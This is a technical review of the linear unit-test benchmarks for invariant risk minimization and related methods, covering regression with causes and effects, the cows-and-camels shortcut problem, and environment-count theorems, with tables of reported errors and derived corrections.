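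With the default settings, only IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to the Oracle, and only on the regression problem. Aubin and colleagues concluded that current methods could not capture invariances even in small linear problems.

Poor tuning caused part of that failure. De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo, in *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, report that with better hyperparameters, established algorithms can solve one of the problems. They also propose a revised suite, on which AND-mask does best. Orvieto and Parascandolo helped invent AND-mask, so an independent replication would be useful.

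The successes also depend on the settings. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, point out that the suite always draws the true weights from distributions of the same scale. In similar regression problems, they found that IRMv1 did better than ERM when the weights were roughly the usual size and worse when they were much smaller.

Some later papers use only part of the suite, which makes their results harder to compare. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) covers all six problems, with three and with six environments. Wang and colleagues use only the four classification problems. Koyama and Yamaguchi do the same in a later version of *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), leaving out the regression problem because the distribution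 of its target given the invariant features differs between environments. Examples 1 and 1s therefore have an invariant mechanism under the looser definition of a valid intervention but not under the strict one.

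## Regression from causes and effects

Example 1 of the suite extends the three-variable problem to more variables. It tests whether a method predicts the target from its causes, even though the effects often predict better.

### How the data are made

In place of X1 there are five causes, and in place of X2 there are five effects. Between them sits a list T of five hidden numbers, from which the target is computed. As Aubin and colleagues print the equations, each environment has its own noise variance σ², and the data come from:

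- causes ← noise with variance σ²
- T ← A · causes + noise with variance σ²
- effects ← B · T + noise with variance 1
- Y ← the average of the five numbers in T

A and B are random matrices with standard normal entries. The three default environments, E0, E1 and E2, have printed variances of 0.1, 1.5 and 2. Any further environment gets a variance chosen at random between 0.01 and 10.

In Aubin and colleagues' equations, the mapping B from the target Y to its effects stays the same between environments, although they write that it changes. The noise in the effects also stays the same. The best prediction of Y from the effects does change, because it depends on how noisy Y is.

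This design rules out some methods in advance. Domain-adversarial training, for example, is designed to find features that have the same distribution in every environment. The variance of the causes changes between environments, so such a method would have to discard the inputs it needs. ICP fails because the residuals change too, as explained earlier.

### The scores

The table gives the mean squared errors on the shuffled test sets, for Example 1 and for its scrambled copy, Example 1s.

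| Method | E0 | E1 | E2 | Average | 1s, E0 | 1s, E1 | 1s, E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.05 | 11.27 | 19.93 | 10.42 | 0.05 | 11.24 | 20.06 |
| AND-mask | 0.11 | 11.39 | 20.28 | 10.59 | 0.07 | 12.13 | 21.52 |
| IRMv1 | 0.20 | 11.98 | 21.27 | 11.15 | 0.19 | 11.92 | 21.08 |
| ERM | 1.62 | 14.25 | 24.22 | 13.36 | 1.61 | 14.23 | 24.14 |
| IGA | 4.47 | 18.46 | 29.48 | 17.47 | 4.55 | 18.68 | 29.81 |

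Average error understates the differences between the methods. On average, ERM's error is only 28% above the Oracle's, and IRMv1's is 7% above. In E0, ERM's error is 32 times the Oracle's and IRMv1's is 4 times. E1 and E2 make up more than 99% of the Oracle's total error, and nearly all of that is noise that no method could predict. ERM's error exceeds the Oracle's by more in E2 (4.29) than in E0 (1.57), but E2 also has an unavoidable error of about 20.

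The noisy environments also separate the methods less reliably. In E2, IRMv1's error is 1.34 above the Oracle's, a gap no larger than the spread that Aubin and colleagues report for IRMv1 over 50 repetitions. In E0, the gap is 0.15 and the spread is 0.04.

Scrambling makes almost no difference to IRMv1, ERM or IGA. AND-mask, whose updates depend on the coordinates, gets slightly worse in the two noisy environments. With more environments, AND-mask and IRMv1 come close to the Oracle on both versions, while IGA does no better than ERM. Adding effects to the inputs doesn't hurt AND-mask or IRMv1, but IGA's error jumps when the first effect is added. This jump fits the three-variable example, where IGA's gradients match only at the shortcut.

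### Which noise levels produced these scores

The printed equations don't match the scores. In the equations, the part of Y that the causes can't predict is the average of five independent noise terms, which has variance σ²/5. The Oracle's error should then be about 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4, but it is 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93.

The scores do fit if 0.1, 1.5 and 2 are standard deviations and Y is the plain sum of the five numbers in T. The unpredictable part then has variance 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, 5 × 1.5² = 11.25 and 5 × 2² = 20. Both assumptions are needed, since variances with a plain sum would give 0.5, 7.5 and 10, and standard deviations with an average would give 0.002, 0.45 and 0.8. This is an inference from the scores and could be checked against the published code.

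The difference matters to anyone who rebuilds the problem from the paper. The noisiest environment has 20 times the noise variance of the quietest with the printed variances, and 400 times with the inferred ones. In the three-variable example, ERM on an equal mix of environments with e² = 0.01, 2.25 and 4 puts a weight of 0.68 on X2. After shuffling, its error is 48 times the minimum in the quietest environment and about 2.5 times in each of the others. With the printed variances, the ratio in the quietest environment is 5 instead of 48.

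E0 is so revealing because even a modest weight on X2 adds a lot of error there. The noise in X2 always has variance 1, a hundred times the variance of the noise in Y in E0. In Example 1 itself, ERM and IGA both do worse in E0 than a model that always predicts zero, which would have an error of roughly 0.3 if the weights are as large as printed, and less if they are smaller.

The quiet environment probably also explains AND-mask's good result. In the earlier example with e² = 1 and 4, the weight on X2 rose to 0.5 before the two environments disagreed. An environment with e² = 0.01 makes them disagree much sooner, and the weight stops at about 0.02 or below if training starts from zero weights, takes small steps and requires full agreement. AND-mask's success here is therefore weak evidence of how it would do if every environment were moderately noisy.

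### The eight settings of 2019

Example 1 comes from the first experiment in the original IRM paper. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced X1 and X2 with ten variables each and made three yes-or-no choices, which gave eight settings:

- The environment changes either the noise in Y or the noise in the effects.
- A hidden ten-dimensional variable either influences the causes, Y and the effects, or is absent.
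- The inputs are either scrambled or left as they are.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" included the hidden variable to see what happens when the model's assumptions are wrong. Each run used 1,000 examples from each of three environments, in which the changing noise had standard deviations of 0.2, 2 and 5. IRMv1's penalty strength was chosen by its performance in the environment with a standard deviation of 5.

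The weights on the causes and on the effects were scored separately. IRMv1 had the most accurate weights in all eight settings, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP, as usual, rejected most inputs, which kept the weights on the effects small but made the weights on the causes badly wrong.

Krueger and colleagues reran these settings with IRM and their own method, risk extrapolation. The table shows the average squared errors of the weights over seven trials for the settings without a hidden variable or scrambling.

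| What the environment changes | IRM, causes | IRM, effects | Risk extrapolation, causes | Risk extrapolation, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Noise in Y | 0.005 | 0.103 | 0.039 | 19.15 |

IRM and risk extrapolation do about equally well in the first row, but in the second, risk extrapolation puts very large weights on the effects. Example 1 keeps only the second kind of change, so it favours IRM over any method designed to equalise errors.

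Two details can mislead a reader who compares the papers. The 2019 text uses "homoskedastic", which normally means constant noise, for the settings where the noise in Y changes, while Krueger and colleagues use the label the other way round. In the scrambled settings without a hidden variable, the reported error for the effects is zero for every method, including a version of risk extrapolation that got the causes badly wrong. That probably reflects how the score was calculated, so only the error for the causes is informative there.

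### Equal errors and equal regression functions

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) works out when the two approaches pick different predictors, and Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes the same analysis. Take the three-variable example, but let the noise in X1, Y and X2 have separate variances v1, vY and v2. The error of the model α1·X1 + α2·X2 is

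(α1 + α2 − 1)² · v1 + (α2 − 1)² · vY + α2² · v2.

The error stays the same only if the factor multiplying each changing variance is zero. If v2 changes, α2 must be 0, and the best remaining predictor is X1. If vY changes, α2 must be 1, and the best remaining predictor is X2. If both change independently, no model can satisfy both conditions.

IRM instead requires equal regression functions, meaning the same average value of Y given the model's features. With enough variety among the environments, the two approaches select the following:

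| Variances that change | Equal errors | Equal regression functions |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | A mix of X1 and X2 | The same mix |
| v2, or v1 and v2 | X1 | X1 |
| vY | X2 | X1 or a mix |
| v1 and vY | X2 | X1 |
| vY and v2, or all three | No solution | X1 |

Example 1 belongs in the fourth row.

The first row corrects a mistake in the 2022 paper, which states that when only v1 changes, the best model with equal errors uses X1 alone if vY is smaller than v2, and X2 alone if v2 is smaller. A mix of X1 and X2 has lower error. For example, in the earlier variant with both variances at 1, (X1 + X2)/2 has half the error of X1. Neither approach isolates the cause when only v1 changes.

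The third row is less favourable to IRM than the paper suggests. Suppose v1 is always 4, v2 is always 1, and vY is 1 in one environment and 9 in the other. The feature X2 − X1/2 has a variance of 2 + vY, and its covariance with Y is also 2 + vY, so its best multiplier is 1 in both environments and it satisfies IRM's constraint. Its error is 2 in both, while the error of X1 is 1 and 9. IRM selects this feature over X1 because its total error is lower. If v1 also changes, as in Example 1, the best multiplier no longer stays at 1 and the feature fails the constraint.

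For finding causes, requiring equal regression functions is better because it needs a weaker assumption, allowing the noise in Y to vary. For steady performance, the 2022 paper favors equal errors, because the error of predicting from X1 grows without limit as Y gets noisier, while the error of predicting from X2 stays at v2. That advantage lasts only as long as nothing disturbs X2. The test set is shuffled to disturb the effects, so a method that equalizes errors should fail Example 1 even when it works as intended. Aubin and colleagues did not include such a method in their comparison.

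Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by subtracting the variance of Y from the error in each environment, so that noisy environments would count for less, but the correction didn't work. In the original example, with e² as the environment's variance, the corrected score of X1 is e² − 2e² = −e², which still varies between environments. A model that always predicts zero gets a corrected score of 2e² − 2e² = 0 in every environment, so the correction makes a useless model look perfectly stable.

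### Whether the mechanism is invariant at all

Koyama and Yamaguchi left out Examples 1 and 1s because the distribution of Y given the causes differs between environments, although its mean stays the same.

In the three-variable example, the best prediction of Y when X1 = 1 is 1 in every environment. But the probability that Y exceeds 2 is practically zero when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 31% when it is 2. A model's estimate of the mean would therefore hold in a new environment, but its estimate of the uncertainty would be badly wrong.

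This is a fair reason to leave the problem out of a test of their theory. It is weaker as an objection to the test itself, which scores predictions by squared error, because the best prediction under squared error depends only on the mean. Many real targets are also noisier in some places than in others, so a method that can't handle this is limited. The omission removes a problem on which IGA did worse than ERM in the original comparison. Koyama and Yamaguchi's own linear example, which IGA solves, keeps the noise in Y fixed.

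### Sensitivity to the size of the weights

IRMv1's success may also depend on arbitrary choices in the equations. Xiao and Madhyastha found that IRMv1 beat ERM when the random true weights had a scale of 0.35 but lost to it at 0.1. This reversal occurred in all four of their regression settings, with and without a hidden variable and with two kinds of noise. ERM gave the same result whether they solved it exactly or by gradient descent, so poor training of ERM doesn't explain the reversal.

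They also report that the original experiments set every optimal weight to 1, although the 2019 paper describes random Gaussian weights. IRMv1 fixes its dummy classifier at 1, and their explanation is that the method works well when the optimal weights are close to this value and gets worse as the weights move away from it.

That explanation can't be complete, because the dummy classifier multiplies the model's output and places no limit on the weights inside the model. A weak signal may be a better explanation. If Y ← 0.1·X1 + noise, and X1 and the noise have the same variance, a model that always predicts zero has an error only 1% higher than the correct model and a penalty of exactly zero. Moving from this useless solution to the correct one therefore barely lowers the IRMv1 objective.

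Scale also affects how to read the 2019 scores. Suppose Y has variance 2 and X2 ← 10·Y + noise with variance 1. The best weight on X2 alone is about 0.1, and X2 explains 99.5% of the variance of Y. If X2 ← 0.1·Y + noise instead, the best weight is about 0.2 but X2 explains only 2%, so the much stronger shortcut has the smaller weight. The size of the weights on the effects therefore reliably measures reliance only when it is exactly zero or when the compared problems have the same scale.

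### Sensitivity to the choice of environments

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, varied the environments instead. Their data had five causes with standard deviation e, a target equal to the sum of the causes plus noise of variance 1, and five effects, each equal to the target plus noise with standard deviation e. They trained IRMv1 on two environments, which they made more and more alike.

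The table gives the average squared error per weight. The last two columns are for ordinary least squares on an equal mix of the two environments. These values follow from the equations and are not from their paper.

| Values of e | IRMv1, causes | IRMv1, effects | Least squares, causes | Least squares, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
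| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

Yoshida and Slavakis blame the penalty. They prove that it must be small for any model whose training error is small enough, whether or not the model is invariant. Such models are easy to find in this regression problem. The correct predictor has an error of 1, while the average of the five effects has an error of e²/5, which is 0.008 and 0.072 in the most similar pair of environments, so its penalty is small too.

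But a blind penalty should only reduce IRMv1 to ERM, and in the last row IRMv1's weights are worse than those of least squares on both measures, so trouble with optimization or tuning probably contributed. Yoshida and Slavakis's best variant, which extrapolates the penalty to more extreme mixtures of the environments, lowers the error for the causes from 0.80 to 0.22 in the middle row. In the last row its error is still 1.01, about the same as setting all the causal weights to zero.

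## Classification with a weak invariant signal and a strong shortcut

In Example 1, the effects carry information about the target that the causes lack. In Example 2, the invariant features completely determine the label, so a method could pass just by fitting its training data perfectly. None of the four methods in the original comparison did, and all had errors between 40% and 50%.

### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

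Each example is an animal on a background. Aubin and colleagues build it from ten numbers:

- Five animal features average +0.01 for a cow and −0.01 for a camel.
- Five background features average +1 for grass and −1 for sand.
- The label is "cow" if the animal features add up to more than zero.

The noise in each group of features is proportional to the group's scale, with a variance of 0.1 before scaling. The sum of the animal features is about seven standard deviations from zero, so the noise almost never changes a label. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples in the three default environments, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the animals. Any additional environment has a match rate between 90% and 100%.

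The task is difficult because the animal features are 100 times smaller than the background features. Weights of 1 on the background features give a total of about 5 for grass, while the animal features need weights of 100 to give the same total for a cow. A regularizer that penalizes squared weights therefore adds a penalty of 5 for the background solution and 50,000 for the animal solution. Gradient descent also favors the background features, because the gradient for an animal weight starts out about 100 times smaller. Adam makes step sizes more similar across weights but also limits them. At a learning rate of 0.001, it moves a weight by roughly 10 at most in 10,000 steps.

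Example 2 therefore tests whether a method can reach a perfect rule when a slightly imperfect one is much easier to learn.

### The score of a pure background detector

A classifier that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand errs on 5%, 3% and 1% of the training data. Shuffling makes the background independent of the animal. In E0, the share of grass is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, so the classifier errs on cows that received sand and camels that received grass:

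0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.428.

The same calculation gives 0.50 in E1 and 0.42 in E2. The table compares these values with the shuffled test errors in Example 2.

| | E0 | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only (calculated) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| IRMv1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| IGA | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| AND-mask | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| ERM | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

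IRMv1 and IGA behaved exactly like background detectors. On the scrambled copy, Example 2s, all four methods scored 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42.

The match doesn't prove that these models gave the animal no weight. When animal and background clash, the classifier is right only if the animal's evidence is larger, which takes weights about 100 times as large as those on the background. If all five features in a group have the same weight, the printed equations give these errors in E0:

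| Animal weight divided by background weight | Training error | Shuffled error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 42.8% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 42.8% |
| 75 | 4.6% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 21.4% |
| 133 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The score is almost all or nothing. A ratio of a little under 75 would produce ERM's 40%, so ERM may have come most of the way to the right answer even though its score barely reflects this.

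### Why the invariance penalty hardly objects

The exact IRM constraint would rule out the background as a feature if training uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. An animal on grass is a cow with probability 89% in E0, 97% in E1 and 99.6% in E2, so no single classifier based on the background is optimal in all three environments.

IRMv1's penalty is much weaker. Suppose a background detector outputs +a for grass and −a for sand. The gradient that IRMv1 squares is then

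a · (the model's confidence − the match rate).

At 97% confidence, a is about 3.5. The gradient is 0.07 in E0, 0 in E1 and −0.07 in E2, and its squares sum to 0.01. The total cross-entropy is 0.40, so at λ = 1 the penalty adds only about 2% to the objective.

If the background always matched the animal, even this small penalty would approach zero as a grew. The gradient would be −a times the probability given to the wrong label, and its square is 0.001 at a = 5 and 0.0000002 at a = 10. Aubin and colleagues warn that more spurious features make a perfect fit to the training data more likely, and that a penalty computed from training error may then fail to exclude them. Deng and Jia (2022) demonstrate such a fit in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They gave random labels to n random points in n dimensions, with n from 100 to 10,000,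 and a linear classifier separated the points in all 100 runs.

The default version of Example 2 is not in that situation. It has only five background features, and about 900 of its 30,000 training examples show an animal on the wrong background. The penalty is small because the match rates are all high and close together.

### Why invariance is not enough

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that problems like this expose a gap in the invariance principle itself, not just in IRMv1. They call invariant features "fully informative" if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once these features are known. Example 2 fits this description, but Examples 1 and 3 do not. They believe that most datasets labelled by people fit it, since someone labelling a picture of a cow normally looks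 at the cow. An exception is a photograph so blurred that the labeller has to guess from the background.

Their argument starts from a case with one animal feature and one background feature. In slightly simplified form, each feature is +1 or −1, the label is the sign of the animal feature, and the background usually matches. A classifier with an animal weight of 1 and a background weight of 0.9 makes no errors, because a cow on sand still scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is positive. The same is true of any classifier whose animal weight is larger than its background weight. All these classifiers are optimal in every environment and satisfy IRM's constraint when error is the share of wrong labels. Even infinitely many environments would not rule out the ones that use the background, whereas in linear regression, enough varied environments single out the invariant predictor.

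The classifiers differ only on inputs that training never contained. If a new environment has a background value of −2, the weights of 1 and 0.9 give a cow 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is wrong. What a method can guarantee therefore depends on the support of the features, meaning the set of values they can take. Ahuja and colleagues assume that a linear rule on the invariant features sets the label, possibly with random flips at a fixed rate below one half. They also assume that the invariant features are bounded in training and leave a gap between the two classes. Their theorems then cover three cases:

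| What new environments may contain | Result |
|---|---|
| New values of the invariant features | No algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error |
| Only combinations of invariant and spurious features that occur in training | ERM and IRM both succeed, even if they use the spurious features |
| Familiar invariant features with new values of the spurious ones | ERM and IRM can fail |

The impossibility result holds because, with two or more invariant features, many boundaries fit through the gap between the training cows and camels. These boundaries agree on all the training data but not on every possible animal, and nothing in the data shows which one is correct. Deng and Jia point out that the theory doesn't need full overlap, only that every boundary that is best on the training animals is also best on the new ones.

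The shuffled test data in Example 2 belongs in the middle row of the table. All four pairings of animal and background occur in training, and shuffling only makes the rare pairings more common. According to Ahuja and colleagues' theorem, a classifier with no training error would pass this test whether or not it used the background. They treat Example 2 as a case where ERM and IRM should fail, but the theorem implies that these methods fail because training does not reach zero error. Testing the last row would require backgrounds unlike any in the training set.

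### How an information bottleneck removes the shortcut

An information bottleneck favours representations that keep as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. Ahuja and colleagues measure that information by entropy. With two features and a match rate of 95%, the animal alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and the animal and background together have 1.29 bits. The background alone also has 1 bit, but predicting the label from it produces errors. The animal alone therefore has the lowest entropy of the representations that produce no errors.

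The general proof covers the last row of the table, with one more assumption: in training, the spurious features equal a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded, zero-mean noise. The output of a classifier that uses the spurious features then has one part that depends on the invariant features and one that is pure noise. If the classifier labels all the training data correctly whether the noise raises or lowers its output, it also does so without the noise. Removing the noise lowers the entropy, so the solution with the lowest entropy gives the spurious features no weight.

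The bottleneck alone can also pick the wrong features. Suppose the label depends on whether two coin flips differ, with occasional errors, and a spurious feature copies the label more accurately than the coins predict it. The copy is simpler than the pair of coins, at 1 bit against 2, and more accurate in training. Only an invariance requirement rejects it, because the accuracy of the copy varies between environments. For this reason Ahuja and colleagues combine the two ideas in IB-IRM, which minimizes

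Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1} R_e(w·Φ)‖² + γ · Var(Φ) ].

The variance of the model's output replaces its entropy, which is hard to optimize. Variance is a reasonable substitute because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so low variance implies a low upper bound on entropy. Setting λ to zero gives IB-ERM, which ignores the environments. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) proposes a similar combination for deep networks, with mutual information in both terms.

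In the two-feature case, suppose the model gives weight α to the animal and β to the background, with equal numbers of cows and camels. Its output in the direction of the correct label is α + β when the animal and background match and α − β when they clash. Without the variance term, a larger output always lowers the loss, so increasing β keeps lowering the loss on the 95% of examples that match. With the term, the loss on each example is lowest at a single output, which is about 1.18 for cross-entropy with γ = 0.1. Matching and clashing examples can both reach that output only if β is zero.

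This suits Example 2 because the variance term depends on the outputs, not the weights, so it does not penalize large animal weights in themselves. An output of 1.18 needs weights of only about 24.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove that the term speeds up learning. In the two-feature case, gradient descent eventually finds the right classifier without the term, but very slowly. With a match rate of 90% and γ = 0.58, the background weight is still at least 9% of the animal weight under ERM by the time it has fallen to 0.1% under IB-ERM.

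### Scores on the suite

Ahuja and colleagues followed the suite's procedure. The table gives errors averaged over environments, as squared error for Example 1 and as the share of wrong labels for the other examples.

| Problem | Environments | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 1 | 6 | 33.74 | 23.04 | 32.03 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
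| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s | 6 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Scrambling barely changes the scores on Examples 1 and 3. IB-ERM nearly solves Example 2 in both versions, while IRMv1 remains better on Examples 1 and 3. The theory predicts this division. Choosing settings on ordinary validation data does no harm in Example 2, because the animal rule has the lowest error on that data too.

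IB-IRM is meant to work in both kinds of problem, but its error on Example 2 rises from 0.00 with three environments to 0.43 with six. Ahuja and colleagues suggest better tuning for the cases where IB-IRM does worse than IB-ERM. IB-IRM's two penalties may also conflict. The variance term keeps the outputs small, while IRMv1's penalty on an accurate classifier disappears only when the outputs are zero or so large that increasing them further brings no benefit.

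### More environments

When Aubin and colleagues added environments, ERM still outperformed IRMv1 and AND-mask on both versions of the problem. The exception was IGA, whose error fell sharply on Example 2 but not on Example 2s.

IGA's penalty does push the model in a useful direction here, toward larger animal weights. For a pure background detector, the gradient for each background weight is roughly the model's confidence minus the match rate. The gradients in E0 and E2 therefore differ by 0.04 however confident the model is, so changing the background weights can't remove the difference. Increasing the animal weights can remove it, because the model can then fit the examples in every environment. Extra environments strengthen this push because their match rates span a wider range than those of the original three.

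This gain probably disappears after scrambling because Adam depends on the choice of axes. ERM shows a weaker form of the same pattern in Ahuja and colleagues' results. With six environments instead of three, its error falls from 0.42 to 0.37 on Example 2 but does not fall on Example 2s.

IGA's scores also depend on how long it trains. For *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi reran the tests with 50,000 steps instead of 10,000 and trained the size of IGA's adaptation step. They say these two changes probably explain why their IGA results differ from the original ones.

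### Plain ERM with one more layer

The most serious objection to Example 2 comes from an appendix in which Deng and Jia trained ERM on the problem with its original match rates. They used a single linear layer, then added a second linear layer in front, which doesn't change the functions the model can represent. With one, three and six environments, the single layer had errors of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.46. With the extra layer, all three errors fell to 0.00, with and without scrambling. IRMv1 improved in the same way, except for an error of 0.04 on the scrambled problem with six environments.

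They chose the settings with the help of 20 test examples, which the suite's procedure doesn't allow, but they did so for both models.

Deng and Jia do not explain the effect. A likely reason is that the weights of two layers multiply. If Adam can move each weight by about 10, a single layer reaches a weight of 10 on an animal feature, while two layers with ten hidden units can reach a combined weight of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Dividing each input by its standard deviation, a routine step in data preparation, would also remove the factor of 100 in Example 2, but not in Example 2s, where nearly every coordinate contains some background.

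ERM can solve Example 2 from a single environment, so a good score is not evidence that a method has used differences between environments. A poor score may only mean that the method's weights grew too slowly, which fits the finding that better tuning alone can solve one of the suite's problems.

### When the shortcut is the simpler feature

Deng and Jia also made the problem harder by making the background always match the animal, so nothing in the training data shows which of the two decides the label. With three environments, ERM and IRMv1 both had an error of 0.45, as a background detector would. IB-ERM had an error of 0.22, which rose to 0.41 after scrambling. Trying ten settings instead of three lowered the error after scrambling to 0.09. The bottleneck does better here only because the animal features happen to have lower entropy than the background features.

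A counterexample reverses that advantage. The invariant feature is −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign decides the label. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 in one training environment and +0.5 or −0.5 in the other, always with the same sign as the label. Both features predict perfectly in training, but the spurious one has lower entropy (1 bit, against about 2.6), so IB-ERM and IB-IRM select it. If its sign flips in a new environment, both methods misclassify every example. Deng and Jia prove that both methods fail whenever the spurious features separate the classes in all training environments and have lower entropy than the invariant ones. This could easily happen with photographs, where the colour of the ground is a much simpler feature than the shape of a cow.

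Their remedy is to have a person label altered examples. After IB-ERM has learned a feature, their method sets it to a very high and then a very low value, leaving the rest of the example unchanged, and the person gives the correct label for each version. If the two labels agree, the feature is spurious, so the method removes it and trains again. On a linear problem with a simpler shortcut, this method had an error of 0.00 with three environments, while the errors of ERM, IRMv1, IB-ERM and IB-IRM ranged from 0.33 to 0.50. The comparison is uneven because none of the other methods uses labels for altered examples.

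## Classification with a small invariant margin and too few environments

ERM can solve Example 2 from a single environment because the animal features determine the label completely. In Example 3, a rule based on the invariant features makes some errors, while a rule based on the spurious features makes almost none. A method therefore has to accept lower training accuracy to find the invariant rule, and it can tell that the more accurate rule is a shortcut only by comparing environments.

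### How the data are made

The problem is a linear version of a spiral-shaped one by Parascandolo and colleagues. A fair coin flip decides the class of each example. The ten inputs then follow from the class, as Aubin and colleagues print the equations:

- The five invariant features average +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, in every environment.
- The five spurious features average +μ in one class and −μ in the other, where μ is a list of five standard normal numbers that differs from one environment to the next.
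- Every feature has noise with a variance of 0.1.

The margin is the distance from a class's mean to the boundary between the classes. The squared margin is 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 for the invariant features and about 5, on average, for the spurious ones. The spurious features therefore separate the classes about ten times as widely, but in a different direction in each environment.

### The printed noise does not fit the Oracle

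The best invariant rule adds up the five invariant features. Their sum averages +0.5 or −0.5 and, with the printed variance, has a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.1) = 0.71. Each average is therefore 0.71 standard deviations from the boundary, which gives an error of 24%. The Oracle's reported error is 0.00, even though it can't do better than this rule.

As in Example 1, 0.1 is probably a standard deviation. The sum then has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the error is 1.3%. This fits both the remark by Aubin and colleagues that the invariant features incur a "small amount" of error and the Oracle's error of 0.01 in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. It doesn't quite fit the original error of 0.00, which would need a standard deviation below about 0.087 instead of 0.1. The printed equations don't explain this difference.

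Rebuilding the problem with the printed variance makes the test much less informative. Guessing gives an error of 50%, so the range between success and failure shrinks from about 49 percentage points to 26.

### The invariant features are not causes

In these equations, all ten inputs are effects of the label, so the correct set of causes is empty. ICP would correctly return the empty set, because the two labels are equally likely in every environment and the empty subset therefore passes the invariance test. However, this result would not provide a useful predictor.

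A method that passes Example 3 has found a stable predictor rather than causes. As in the reversed three-variable example, the data could not show the direction of causation. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that, in data of this form, the invariant features could equally well cause the label. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, one could produce exactly the same distribution by drawing the invariant features first, then drawing the label with log-odds equal to 20 times their sum, and then generating the spurious features from the label.

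### Counting equations

Suppose a rule uses only the spurious features, with weights p. In environment e, its output averages p·μ_e in one class and −p·μ_e in the other. For Gaussian noise, the best multiplier for such an output is twice its class average divided by its variance. The noise is the same everywhere in Example 3, so the rule satisfies IRM's constraint if

p·μ_e = c for every training environment e,

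where c is any number other than zero. Each environment contributes one linear equation, and there are as many unknown weights as spurious features. (The value of c doesn't matter, since doubling p doubles c.) A solution generally exists until the environments outnumber the spurious features.

Suppose, for example, that two spurious features have averages (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in another. The weights (0.2, 0.4) give an output of 1 in both, so this shortcut looks invariant. Adding a third environment at (−1, 1) shows that it isn't, because the output there is 0.2. Adding one at (5, 0) instead would not help, because that point lies on the line through the first two and the output is again 1.

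By the same reasoning, the default version of Example 3 looks unfair. With three environments, the equations leave a three-dimensional space of spurious directions along which the outputs, given the label, have exactly the same distribution in every training environment. These directions therefore meet the definition of invariant features in the training data. In the scrambled copy, Example 3s, nothing in the data distinguishes them from the five truly invariant directions. Failing the default version is thus weak evidence against a method, because even unlimited data from those three environments would not determine which directions are invariant.

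### The linear theorem

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the threshold is exact for a whole class of problems. They make these assumptions:

- The label has two values with fixed probabilities.
- Given the label, the features are Gaussian, and only the averages and variances of the spurious ones differ between environments.
- The input is a fixed linear mixture of the features that loses no information, which covers scrambling.
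- The representation is linear, and each environment supplies unlimited data.

Let d_s be the number of spurious features. With more than d_s environments, any representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and supports a useful classifier uses no spurious features. With d_s or fewer environments, if the average spurious feature vectors of the environments are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has strictly lower error than the best invariant predictor. Even perfect optimization of IRM's objective then yields a predictor that uses spurious features.

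For Example 3, the threshold is six environments. An earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues would require seven, and it didn't cover cases with fewer.

The favourable half of the theorem also needs two technical conditions. No environment's average may be a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1, which excludes cases like (5, 0) above. The variances must differ in a suitable way. Example 3 breaks this second condition because all its variances are equal, but the threshold still holds there. Subtracting one environment's equation from the others gives p·(μ_e − μ_1) = 0, and five independent differences leave only p = 0. The same subtraction works for representations that mix invariant and spurious features.

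Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the theorem on data with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. At test time they reversed the link between the spurious features and the label. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM, but with more than six it did far better. In some runs it succeeded with exactly six, perhaps because only one shortcut solution remains then and the optimizer can miss it.

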